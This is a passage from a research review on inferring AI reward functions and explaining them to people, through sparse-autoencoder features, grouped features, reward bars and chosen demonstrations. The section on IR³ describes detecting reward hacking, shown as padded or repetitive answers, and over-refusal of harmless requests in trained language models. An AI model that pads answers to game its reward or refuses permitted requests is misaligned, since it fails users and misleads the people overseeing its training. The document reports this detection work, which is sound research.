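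The method's uncertainty estimates can also show when a text is too unusual for the inferred reward to be trusted. Uncertainty about a text's reward had a correlation of 0.989 with its distance from the training examples. Some of this correlation follows from the formula, since uncertainty about the weights matters more when the features take extreme values, but the estimates are still useful as a warning. The method did less well when the goal was helpfulness. The inferred reward identified the trained model's answer about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

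An auditor with statistical training could use these results to decide how much to trust an inferred reward. A member of the public would not learn from them what a chatbot is trying to achieve, because the features are unnamed. Neither group of researchers tested its output on readers.

### Putting names to the features

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, go a step further and attach English labels to the parts of an inferred reward. They first train a reward network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains four answers by the earlier model. The probability that it picks answer i is

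P(i) = exp(Rᵢ) / Σ exp(Rⱼ)

where the sum runs over all five answers. If training succeeds, the reward is high for answers that have become more likely. In an invented example, training raises the probability of a cautious answer from 10% to 40% and lowers that of a blunt one from 10% to 5%. The first is now 4 times as likely as before and the second half as likely, so the cautious answer's reward is higher by log(4 / 0.5), or about 2.1.

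The inferred reward therefore describes only what training changed in the model's behavior. If both versions answer in complete sentences, the reward will not reflect that. Scores can be compared only between answers to the same prompt, because each prompt has its own unknown constant.

Beigi and colleagues checked the method against five known reward models. They state that the correlation with the known reward was at least 0.89 in every case, but the rank correlations in their detailed results range from 0.81 to 0.89. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred answers from models retrained on the inferred rewards to the original models' answers 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

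The inferred reward is a network with 98 million parameters. To break it down, Beigi and colleagues use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that converts the first network's internal numbers into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one answer. The reward then becomes a weighted sum of those features. For example, an answer that scores 3.1 might get 2.0 for addressing the question, 1.4 for restating it and −0.3 for hedging.

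They look for *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what people wanted, for example by padding its answers. They collect 100 to 500 examples of a known flaw and flag any feature that adds an unusually large amount to the reward on them. For models that wrote too much, they found 22 such features and grouped them into four families: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For models that refused too often, they found 19 features, including stock refusals and hedging.

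They report a precision above 90%, which they describe sometimes as precision in finding flawed features and sometimes as precision in finding flawed answers. Precision is the share of flagged items that are flawed. Their detailed results use other measures. The flagged features separated flawed answers from sound ones with scores of 0.86 to 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Average precision over all possible cut-offs was 0.78 to 0.84. A strict cut-off could give a precision above 90%, but they don't specify one.

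There is better evidence that the flagged features matter. When Beigi and colleagues retrained a model with a penalty on those features, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. The features must therefore have had something to do with the over-refusal, whether or not their names are accurate.

The feature names are less certain. To label a feature, Beigi and colleagues took the 100 passages that activated it most and asked GPT-4o to summarise what they had in common. All the passages came from the flawed examples, so the summary was likely to describe a flaw. A feature labelled "unnecessary caveats" may also be active when a doctor's warning is essential. A lay reader could understand that label but could not tell that it was too narrow. The researchers did not ask people whether the labels were accurate or helpful.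 The method also needs examples of a flaw to find the features behind it, so it is less useful for flaws that nobody suspects.

Another approach is to choose the names first. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* borrows a model that psychologists had developed to explain polite speech. In a typical test, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five, and the speaker must choose among eight phrases such as "amazing" or "not terrible". The model scores each phrase as

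U = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × appearance

where information measures how well the phrase conveys the true rating, kindness how good it makes the baker feel, and appearance how well it presents the speaker as honest or kind. The researchers inferred the weights from the choices that commercial and open-weight language models made. When they instructed the models to be informative or to make people feel good, the weights shifted in the expected direction, and by more than they do when people receive the same instructions.

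These three values are easier for a lay reader to understand than the features a sparse autoencoder produces, although the study did not test this. They also have fixed definitions, so nobody has to guess afterwards what they mean. But the analysis covers only situations like the cake, and it can find only the values on its list.

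## Telling people the reward: weights, grouped features and reward bars

Once the features of a reward function have names, an engineer can tell people what it rewards and how much by listing the weights, merging related features into groups, or drawing bar charts that show how each part of the reward affects one decision. Researchers have tested all three methods on people, but with reward functions the researchers had chosen themselves. Participants never had to deal with an inferred reward that was wrong or uncertain, so the results only show how well people understand correct explanations.

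### All the weights, some of them, or groups

Suppose the delivery robot earns 20 points for a delivery, loses 3 for each muddy cell and loses 1 for each step. An operator who reads all three weights can work out that the robot will go round two muddy cells if the detour adds fewer than six steps.

Shortening the list to the features with the largest weights can badly mislead people. The step has the smallest weight here, but an operator who knew only about the bonus and the mud would expect the robot to go any distance to avoid a puddle. The size of a weight also depends on the unit of measurement, since a penalty per metre is 100 times as large as the same penalty per centimetre. It would be better to keep the features that account for the largest differences in total points between the routes the robot might take.

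The third direct option Sanneman and Shah consider is an *abstraction*, which merges several features into one, such as "rough ground" for mud, gravel and ice.

### Measuring whether people have understood

To compare such explanations, Sanneman and Shah proposed four measures of how well a person understands a reward function:

- *Free response*: the person describes in their own words what the reward function values.
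- *Feature selection*: the person picks out the features that matter from a list.
- *Choosing between trajectories*: the person sees two runs and decides which is better under the reward function.
- *Best demonstration*: the person produces the best run they can.

A version of the best demonstration score that Sanneman and colleagues used later is

score = 1 − (R(best) − R(person)) / (R(best) − R(worst))

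where each R is the total reward that a run earns under the reward function being explained. A perfect run scores 1 and the worst possible run scores 0.

A participant can score highly even after choosing the wrong route. Suppose a participant has at most eight steps to guide the delivery robot, and the muddy cells are the second and third on the muddy route. The dry route earns 20 − 8 = 12 points. A participant who underestimates the mud penalty sends the robot along the muddy route, which earns 20 − 4 − 6 = 10. The worst run enters the mud and shuttles between the two muddy cells until the steps run out, for a total of −29. The best and worst runs are 41 points apart and the participant falls 2 points short of the best, so their score is 1 − 2/41, or 0.95.

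Sanneman and colleagues also asked people to rank the features by importance. They broke each ranking into pairs, such as "mud matters more than steps", and divided the number of pairs found in both the person's ranking and the true one by the number found in either. This score is stricter than the share of pairs the person got right. Suppose the true order is delivery bonus, mud, steps, and someone swaps mud and steps. Two of their three pairs are right, but the two rankings contain four different pairs between them, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

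Knowing the weights is partly separate from knowing what to do with them. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested four measures of this kind on people and analysed which scores rose and fell together. The measures formed two clusters, one for how well a person's features and weights matched the agent's and one for how well the person's resulting behaviour matched the agent's.

All these measures compare a person's answers with the reward function they were told about. If an algorithm had wrongly inferred a mud penalty of 10 for the delivery robot, an operator could learn that figure, plan perfect routes with it and get full marks on every test. But the operator would then expect the robot to take up to nine extra steps to avoid one muddy cell, when a robot with a penalty of 3 would take at most two.

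### How lists and groups compared

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah reported the experiments they had proposed. They compared a broad range of explanations for reward functions with different numbers of features. As the number of features grew, people's workload rose and their understanding fell.

Telling people the reward directly worked well for both simple and complicated reward functions, which gave little support to the earlier expectation that examples of behaviour would work better in complicated settings. But giving people all or nearly all of the reward function also increased their workload. Grouped features helped people understand more than any other approach except direct information. In the most complex settings, they were also associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants.

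The study's measures of understanding may favour direct information. Two of the four measures consist of questions about features, which are easier to answer for someone who has just read a list of features and weights. A list might do less well if participants only had to predict what an agent will do next.

Sanneman later varied how many tasks people had to do at once while receiving the explanation, and how many agents shared the work. The series of experiments pointed to the same trade-off between complete information and workload. Grouping features was a promising compromise, but only if the groups suited the task and the person. People rated situations with more agents more favourably, and Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few with complicated ones.

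### Grouping features automatically

In those experiments, people had to decide by hand which features to merge. Sanneman and colleagues automated the choice with the *information bottleneck*, a method from information theory. It looks for the grouping that maximises

I(Y; Z) − βI(X; Z)

Here X is the original feature, Y is the reward, and Z is the group that the explanation reports. The grouping's *informativeness*, I(Y; Z), measures how much the group reveals about the reward. Its *complexity*, I(X; Z), measures how much the group reveals about the original feature. Both are in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The researcher sets β, and a higher value favours coarser groups. This β is unrelated to the β in maximum-entropy IRL.

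Suppose the delivery robot crosses four equally common surfaces, with a penalty of 0 for paving, 3 for gravel, 3 for mud and 10 for ice. The method could compare these groupings:

| Groups | Complexity | Informativeness | Score with β = 0.5 | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paving, gravel, mud, ice | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Paving, gravel or mud, ice | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Paving, rough ground | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 8.2 |
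| Any surface | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |

The method would merge gravel and mud, because the operator then has less to remember and loses no information about the penalties. It would keep ice separate. With β above 1, it would put all the surfaces in one group, which would give the operator no information.

*Distortion*, in the last column, is the average squared error of the best possible prediction of the penalty from the group. Unlike informativeness, it depends on how far apart the penalties are. An operator who knows only that the average penalty for rough ground is 5.3 points will underestimate the penalty for ice by nearly 5 points.

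Sanneman and colleagues expected higher distortion to go with poorer understanding, and higher complexity with a greater workload. They tested this in two online experiments, each with usable answers from 45 people. In one, participants planned a route across a 5-by-5 grid whose squares were worth between −1 and +1. Half the tasks used a smooth reward, which fell steadily with distance from the best square, and half used random values. The explanation was a heat map that divided the squares into one to eight groups.

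In the other experiment, a colour's reward depended on how much blue it contained, and varied either smoothly or in steps. Participants used a heat map of the colours to plan a route that collected the most valuable samples.

The researchers also needed explanations that were equally complex but less accurate. They made these by grouping on something irrelevant, such as a square's horizontal position, which divided the grid into vertical strips. The correlations were:

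| Reward | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | Weak (not significant) | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, stepped | −0.40 | Weak (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |

Distortion was therefore a good predictor of how well people could rank the features, especially in the grid. The link between complexity and workload was less clear. It was statistically significant for only one of the four rewards, but it became significant in both experiments when the researchers combined each experiment's two rewards and accounted for differences between participants.

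In the colour experiment, the best demonstration scores were not reliably linked to distortion. Sanneman and colleagues give two possible reasons. Some participants found the best route by guessing, even when the explanation was uninformative. Participants also had to look up each sample's colour on a separate chart before they could plan, whereas the heat map in the grid experiment lay directly on the squares they had to cross. An accurate grouping may not help much if people have to translate it before using it.

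The grid results also suggest that people could use the map to find a good path without being able to reproduce the feature ranking behind it. According to the lines the researchers fitted to their data, an explanation with no distortion would produce almost perfect routes but a feature ranking score of only 0.35.

A designer could use these results to set a limit on workload, find the complexity that limit allows, and choose the grouping with the least distortion at that level. But the method starts from the true reward for every feature, which an analyst of someone else's agent does not have. If inference mistakenly put the penalty for ice at 3, the method would merge ice with gravel and mud and report a distortion of zero. The method also doesn't name the groups, which doesn't matter on a heat map, but a written explanation would need a word for "gravel or mud, but not ice".

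### Splitting one decision into reward bars

Lists and groups describe a reward function in general, and the reader has to work out what the agent will do. *Reward decomposition* starts from a particular decision and splits the agent's Q-value into one part for each type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

For the delivery robot at the point where its two routes separate, the parts would be:

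| Part of the reward | Dry route | Muddy route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | −8 | −4 | −4 |
| Mud | 0 | −6 | +6 |
| Delivery | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | +2 |

Researchers usually draw each number as a bar. The robot prefers the dry route by 2 points in total, but only the parts show that it accepts four extra steps to avoid two muddy cells.

Saulières describes two ways to present such a comparison. A *reward difference explanation* gives the last column. A *minimal sufficient explanation* shortens it by keeping just enough of the advantages to outweigh all the disadvantages. Here it would mention only the mud, because that 6-point advantage is larger than the 4 points lost on extra steps. The shorter version suits a display with little space, but it omits what the robot gave up.

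A reward bar shows the total that the agent expects from one type of reward, which depends on how often that reward will occur as well as on its weight. The chosen route is dry, so its bar for mud is zero. Someone who saw only the bars for that route might think that the robot cares about steps and is indifferent to mud. An operator therefore has to compare the bars for both routes to read them correctly.

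The bars also show that a delivery is worth 20 points, which inverse reinforcement learning could not infer from the robot's choice of route, because the figures in the bars come from inside the agent. During training, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward, either in separate networks or in one network with several outputs, and it chooses the action whose Q-values have the highest sum. Researchers first split rewards this way to speed up learning and later used the parts as explanations.

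*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) points out that engineers therefore have to design the agent and its reward function for this kind of explanation. The paper tested a method that works on agents that are already trained. It alters an image of a game to show what would have made the agent choose a different move. In an earlier study, people who saw reward bars reached 60% of the maximum score. The *GANterfactual-RL* participants scored on average only 10% lower, although comparisons between separate studies are rough.

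More recent work has made the reward easier to split and added information about timing. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the Python code of the training reward, identifies its meaningful parts and rewrites the code to return each part separately. This method needs readable code, so it could not split a reward network like those that adversarial IRL produces.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits each part by the step at which the agent expects to receive it. For the delivery robot's muddy route, the chart would show mud penalties at the second and third steps and the delivery bonus at the fourth. For the dry route, it would show the bonus at the eighth step, so a supervisor would know to check on the robot if it had not delivered the parcel by then.

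### Reward bars and saliency maps

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 students who had never taken a course in AI. The study excluded computer science students, but half of the participants studied engineering and 78% had played at least ten hours of real-time strategy games, so the participants were probably better prepared than the general public.

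The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, it had to attack one of four objects on a map, such as an enemy tank or a friendly fort. Its reward had six types, which covered damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. Before each attack, participants predicted the target. They then saw what the agent did, along with one of four explanations:

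- no explanation beyond the game and the score
- reward bars for each possible attack
- *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the map that most affect the agent's predictions
- both reward bars and saliency maps.

The researchers introduced the maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". To make one, they changed a property of an object, such as its health or whose side it was on, and measured how much the agent's predicted reward changed.

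At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their answers against a list of four basic concepts, adding or deducting small amounts for details. Only the people who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who saw neither. As a group, everyone who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than everyone who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). Both groups included the people who saw both explanations, so neither comparison isolates the effect of one explanation used alone.

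People noticed different things depending on which explanation they saw. Of the 46 who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to be destroyed, as 10 of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen the maps.

Reward bars also revealed a fault in the agent. When it was about to attack an enemy, it often predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side. During training it had sometimes attacked at random, and its predictions still included the risk of such accidents after the random attacks had stopped. Eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen reward bars. The fault would have been hard to find from behaviour alone, because the trained agent appeared to attack friendly objects only when it had no other choice.

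Neither explanation consistently helped people predict the next attack. At two decision points, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. At one of these, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. The agent's own health was crucial to that choice, but the bars didn't show this. At four other decision points, at least 75% of the people with no explanation predicted correctly, so an explanation had little room to improve predictions.

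At three more decision points, the people with both explanations made the worst predictions and the people with neither made the best. One person without an explanation correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. People with both explanations tried to reconcile health, friend or enemy status and several charts, and some complained of confusion. At every decision point, having both explanations added more time than bars alone and maps alone added combined. People with both hit the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

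In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of the experiment, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) describe the combination as "far from a panacea" because of its disproportionate mental demands. The students had eight minutes for most decisions, far more than an operator would usually have when deciding whether to stop a machine.

### Reward bars with scenes from the agent's behaviour

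A set of reward bars explains one decision, so someone has to choose which decisions to show. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) combined the bars with HIGHLIGHTS, a program that picks moments when an agent's choice makes a large difference to its expected return. They compared these moments with randomly sampled ones, which mostly show situations that the agent meets often. Half of the participants saw short videos of the moments, and the other half saw still images with reward bars.

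The first study had 127 participants and used simulated cars on a motorway. The researchers trained four agents, which all lost 3 points for a crash but earned different rewards for other behaviour:

| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The second study had 159 participants and used three versions of the video game character Pacman, one that preferred ordinary pills, one that preferred power pills and one that preferred the blue ghosts it can eat after a power pill. In both studies, participants compared two types of reward at a time and judged which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent.

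Reward bars significantly improved the answers in both studies, however the researchers chose the moments. This is a fairly strong result for the bars, since the people who saw them had only still images and lacked the context the films provided. HIGHLIGHTS films helped more than randomly chosen films in the Pacman study but not in the driving study. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to reward bars made no significant difference overall.

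Septon and colleagues suggest that combining reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS films helped when an agent's preferences were close. For the Fast and Furious car, people who saw this combination gave 55% correct answers, compared with 44% for those who saw bars with random moments, but the margins of error overlap considerably. For the Pacman that preferred blue ghosts, people scored 31% on the closest comparison with the combination and 30% with HIGHLIGHTS films alone, so the bars seem to have added almost nothing there.

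The test also suited the bars unusually well, as the researchers acknowledge. In Pacman, the size of a reward does not determine what the agent prefers. An ordinary pill earned 1 point and a power pill 5, but the maze contains so many ordinary pills that an agent trained on those rewards concentrated on them. The researchers therefore based the correct answers on each agent's Q-values and actions, and the bars displayed those same Q-values. Participants could get many answers right by picking the tallest bar. The test shows that non-experts can read such a chart, but not that they could use it to predict a move or notice a mistake.

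Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, paired the bars with videos of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Their program made a simulated car take its second-best action, then drive as usual for seven steps. Participants watched the real car and this alternative diverge on the same stretch of road. The agents had the same rewards as the first three cars in the table, and participants again judged which of two types of reward each agent prioritized.

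In the main study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation. In a second study, 49 people saw a different kind for each agent. The average shares of correct answers were:

| Explanation | Main study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Films of selected moments only | 0.31 | Not tested |
| Films with the alternative outcome | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Alternative outcome and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

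The combination did significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. It helped most with the car that preferred the right-hand lane, whose lane changes were hard to tell apart from its attempts to reach that lane. However, people who saw bars alone got them only for the action the car chose, while people who saw the combination also got bars for the alternative. The chosen action's bars can fail to show what the agent is avoiding, as with the delivery robot's zero for mud, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra bars rather than the films.

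The scores for the single explanations are also hard to interpret. Amitai and colleagues describe them as better than guessing. That is true if participants could also answer that the car was indifferent, as in the earlier studies, because guessing would then score about a third. If they had only two answers to choose from, guessing would score 0.5, and both explanations did worse than that.

People's opinions of the explanations did not match how well they did with them. In the second study, 57% ranked the films of alternative outcomes first, although they scored lowest with these, and 53% ranked the combination last, which one participant found "too confusing". In the main study, people who saw neither reward bars nor alternative outcomes had the fewest correct answers but were at least as satisfied as everyone else. Septon and colleagues similarly found that reward bars improved people's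 answers without making them more confident or satisfied than films did. These results are a reason to be careful with studies that only ask people to rate explanations, such as Gyevnar and colleagues' work on self-driving cars and Cruz and colleagues' work on robots.

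## Showing behaviour chosen to reveal the reward

People can also learn what an agent values by watching it, without seeing any weights or charts. How much they learn depends on which situations they see. A self-driving car alone on a motorway stays in its lane and drives at the speed limit whether its reward function makes it cautious or aggressive. A viewer would learn much more about which it is from a few seconds of the car cutting in front of another vehicle, or braking to merge behind it, than from an hour of driving alone.

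### Choosing demonstrations for a viewer who infers the reward

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, proposed choosing the situations by treating the viewer as someone doing IRL. The engineers know the robot's true weights, w*. The viewer knows which features matter but not their weights. A program then looks for situations E₁ to Eₙ such that, after watching the robot's best run in each one, the viewer gives the true weights the highest possible probability:

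choose E₁, …, Eₙ to maximise P(w* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ)

Here ξᵢ (xi) is the robot's run in situation Eᵢ. The viewer's beliefs follow Bayes' rule, as in Bayesian IRL. A rough sense of the robot's trade-offs is enough if it lets the viewer anticipate what the robot will do, even if they can't state the weights.

The delivery robot shows how the choice works. Its true mud penalty m is 3 and, as before, the viewer starts out thinking that 1, 3 and 5 are equally likely. Watching the robot take the 8-step dry route left that viewer unable to separate 3 from 5. In a second layout, the dry route takes 12 steps, and the muddy route still takes 4 steps and crosses 2 muddy cells. The robot now crosses the mud, which is the better choice if

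4 + 2m < 12, or m < 4.

With β at 1, the probability of crossing is 1 / (1 + exp(2m − 8)), or 0.998, 0.88 and 0.12 for the three penalties. Bayes' rule then gives the last column:

| Mud penalty m | Before watching | After the 8-step detour | After the robot also refuses the 12-step detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The viewer now strongly favours the true penalty. If the robot had repeated its 8-step detour instead, the probability of a penalty of 3 would have fallen to 0.43 and that of 5 would have risen to 0.56. A layout without mud would have taught the viewer nothing, because the robot would take the same route under all three penalties.

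Comparing every possible set of situations would take too long, so Huang and colleagues' program picks the most informative situation first, then repeatedly adds the one that best supplements those already chosen. It stops at ten situations, or earlier if adding another wouldn't help.

This method assumes that the engineers know the true reward. If they have only inferred it, they should film the trained network in the chosen layouts rather than compute the behaviour that the inferred reward implies. If the inferred penalty is 3 and the network still takes the 12-step detour, the engineers will find out that the inference was wrong before they mislead anyone.

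### Viewers who reason approximately

A viewer who reasoned exactly would rule out any weights under which another run would have scored even slightly higher, so a single run could be enough. For example, the delivery robot might come to two muddy cells, one avoidable with 2 extra steps and the other with 4. If it goes round the first and through the second, an exact viewer can infer that m is between 2 and 4, but a real viewer might notice only that the robot went through mud.

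Huang and colleagues therefore also modelled viewers who cannot tell the best run from one that is nearly as good. These models start from the run that would be best under some candidate weights, and measure its distance d from the run the viewer sees. In an all-or-nothing version, the viewer drops the candidate if d is above a cut-off and otherwise keeps it. In a gradual version, the viewer multiplies the candidate's probability by exp(−λd), where λ sets how quickly doubt grows with distance. They measured distance in three ways:

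- *reward*: how many points the observed run loses under the candidate weights, compared with the best run
- *position*: how far apart the two runs are on the road, averaged over time
- *strategy*: zero if both runs follow the same broad plan, such as merging in front, and infinite if they don't.

This gives five models rather than six, because the two versions are identical when distance depends on strategy. The gradual version with reward distance amounts to the maximum-entropy model used for the table above.

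The choice of distance matters for the delivery robot in the second layout. With a penalty of 5, the dry route would be better by only 2 points. A viewer who compares totals might miss this difference and keep 5 as a possibility. A viewer who compares the robot's positions would expect to see it far away on the dry path, and would probably rule out 5 after seeing it in the mud.

### Teaching people how a simulated car drives

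Huang and colleagues tested the models with a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane motorway with one other vehicle. They generated 21,216 situations by varying the car's goal and the other vehicle's lane, distance and speed. The informative situations were of three types: the car had to merge into the other vehicle's lane, the other vehicle was ahead, or it was close behind. In each type, the car could follow one of two strategies. For instance, it could change lanes or speed up when the other vehicle was tailgating it.

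Each participant watched the examples chosen by one model. They then saw six new situations and, for each, chose which of four paths best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was the confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong. Of the 191 people recruited online, 161 passed an attention check.

The exact model chose only one example, since that was enough to eliminate every wrong candidate. People did significantly better with the examples from the all-or-nothing model that used position than with this one example (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference, even though they showed more examples. The number of examples barely correlated with people's scores (0.03). The evidence for the best model is weaker than its p-value suggests, because the researchers picked it as the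 best of five and then compared it with the exact model using the same data.

As a baseline, another 28 people watched eight situations chosen at random. People who saw the best model's examples scored higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The exact model's single example seemed to do worse than the random ones.

People also made a mistake that none of the models had predicted. Those who had seen the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to think it always merged in front. When tested on merging behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. Huang and colleagues therefore added a rule that the examples must cover every strategy the car uses. They tested this rule on another 53 people, showing some of them examples from the best model and others random ones.

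The best model with full coverage did significantly better than the original random examples (p = 0.049), but random examples with full coverage did not (p = 0.159). The effect of coverage by itself fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The test also favoured coverage, because it had one question for each of the six informative strategies, and people who saw full coverage had seen an example of each. The mistake still matters for someone explaining the delivery robot, because a film that shows only detours could leave viewers more confident and more wrong than if they had seen no film.

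### The alternatives a viewer imagines

People learn from a demonstration by comparing it with what they expected, so a program that chooses demonstrations has to guess those expectations. Standard IRL compares the robot's run with runs that make one different move and then continue as well as possible. Few people would think of these alternatives. In one, the delivery robot first avoids the mud and later drives through it, which makes no sense whatever the mud penalty is.

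Lee and colleagues generated the alternatives from beliefs the viewer might plausibly hold. Their program samples reward weights that fit the demonstrations so far and works out the route each implies. It then picks the demonstration that would rule out the largest share of the remaining weights, such as a drive through the mud for a viewer who has seen only detours.

They tested the method on 216 people with three simple games. One was a delivery game with mud and a battery charger, one had two kinds of tile that carried a penalty, and one had a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each move. The researchers drew the objects as plain coloured shapes so nobody could guess that mud was bad. They told participants which features affected the reward and showed them five to seven demonstrations per game. Participants then had to find the robot's best route in six new layouts of each game.

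On difficult layouts, people who saw the method's demonstrations found the best route 44% of the time, compared with 37% for people who saw demonstrations chosen with the standard alternatives. On easy layouts they did worse, at 83% compared with 90%. Overall there was no significant difference, and people rated the method's demonstrations as more mentally demanding.

The new method lowered scores on easy layouts only when its demonstrations did not introduce the features gradually. Half of the participants saw demonstrations that did, beginning with the trade-off between two features. With the new method, people scored 91% on easy layouts when the features were introduced gradually, about the same as with the standard method, and 75% when they were not. A demonstration that contradicts what viewers expect may confuse them if they haven't yet understood the basics.

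Viewers also learn at different speeds, and a list of demonstrations chosen in advance can't adjust to them. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, therefore tested people during the teaching. Their program keeps a large sample of beliefs the viewer might hold about the reward and updates how likely each one is after every demonstration and answer. After a short lesson, such as one on the size of the mud penalty, the viewer predicts the robot's route in a new layout. If the prediction is wrong, the program shows the correct route and a simple demonstration of the point the viewer missed, then gives more tests until the viewer gets one right.

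The researchers analysed results from 204 people in three equal groups, who played the delivery and skateboard games. They measured how far the reward for each person's predicted route fell short of the best possible:

| Teaching | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| The same, with extra demonstrations and repeated tests | 0.24 |

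The full method reduced the shortfall by 43% compared with demonstrations alone, and this was the only significant difference between the groups. Most of the improvement came from the harder skateboard game, where the shortfall fell from 0.62 to 0.33. All groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests in total, so the full method did not give people more material. But it let them practise predicting routes, which was also the final test, so some of the benefit may have come from this practice rather than from well-chosen demonstrations. The groups did not differ in how well they thought they understood the robot.

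### Planning a demonstration around the viewer's beliefs

Huang and colleagues' method needs a list of candidate rewards that includes the true one, and it takes longer as the list grows. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein describe a Bayesian alternative in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They draw sample rewards from an estimate of the viewer's beliefs, then score each action a that the agent could demonstrate in state s:

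score = P(a | s, true reward) / average of P(a | s, sampled reward)

An action scores well if it is likely under the true reward but the viewer does not expect it. After the delivery robot's 8-step detour, the viewer's beliefs imply, on average, a 51% chance that the robot will cross the mud in the second layout. With the true penalty of 3, the chance is 88%, so crossing scores about 1.7. Repeating the 8-step detour scores 0.99, and any route in a layout without mud scores exactly 1.

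For a single choice, the score is the factor by which Bayes' rule changes the viewer's probability for the true reward. This is why the probability of 3 rises from 0.44 to 0.77 when the robot crosses the mud. For longer demonstrations, Choudhury and colleagues treat the choice of actions as a separate planning problem and look for the run with the highest total score. An action the agent would rarely take can also score well if the viewer expects it even less, so a demonstration that included such actions could give a false impression of the agent's usual behaviour.

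They tried the method on a small grid with three goals of different value. A simulated viewer inferred the rewards more accurately from the chosen demonstrations than from ordinary expert behaviour. They have not yet tested it on people or compared it with earlier teaching methods.

### Viewers who imitate instead of inferring

These methods all assume that viewers infer a reward and then work out what the agent would do to maximise it. But people might instead expect the agent to repeat what it did in a similar situation. Someone who watches the delivery robot take an 8-step detour round a puddle may expect a detour round every puddle, without thinking about the penalty for mud. Viewers who predict this way need examples that resemble the situations they will face later, and these may not be the examples that reveal most about the reward.

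Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, built summaries for both kinds of viewer. For viewers who infer rewards, they chose the runs that most narrowed down the possible weights. For imitators, they modelled someone who predicts an action from the most similar examples, and added to the summary the examples that most reduced this person's errors.

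They then asked 147 people to study one summary and predict an agent's actions in nine new situations. One agent moved around a grid of coloured squares, where each colour had its own reward, and the other chose combinations of two drugs for a simulated HIV patient, whose condition appeared as a six-bar chart. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements so that medical knowledge would not help.

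| | Coloured grid | HIV treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the summary for imitators | 38% | 45% |
| Correct with the summary for reward inference | 37% | 33% |
| Expected from guessing | 20% | 25% |
| Described imitating the agent | 15% | 78% |
| Described inferring its reward | 27% | One person |

In the HIV task, most people compared the new charts with those in the summary and copied the treatment from the closest match. They did significantly better with the summary for imitators, so making the wrong assumption about viewers lowered their performance. The format may also have contributed, because the imitators' summary showed 12 separate situations, while the other showed short runs of three steps and may have given people fewer distinct cases to copy.

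On the grid, the type of summary made no difference. How people used it mattered more. Those who described inferring a reward were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitating. Most people's descriptions were too vague to classify, so these figures come from small groups. Some people also used the wrong features. They thought the agent was heading for the middle of the screen, although the instructions stated that only the colours mattered to it.

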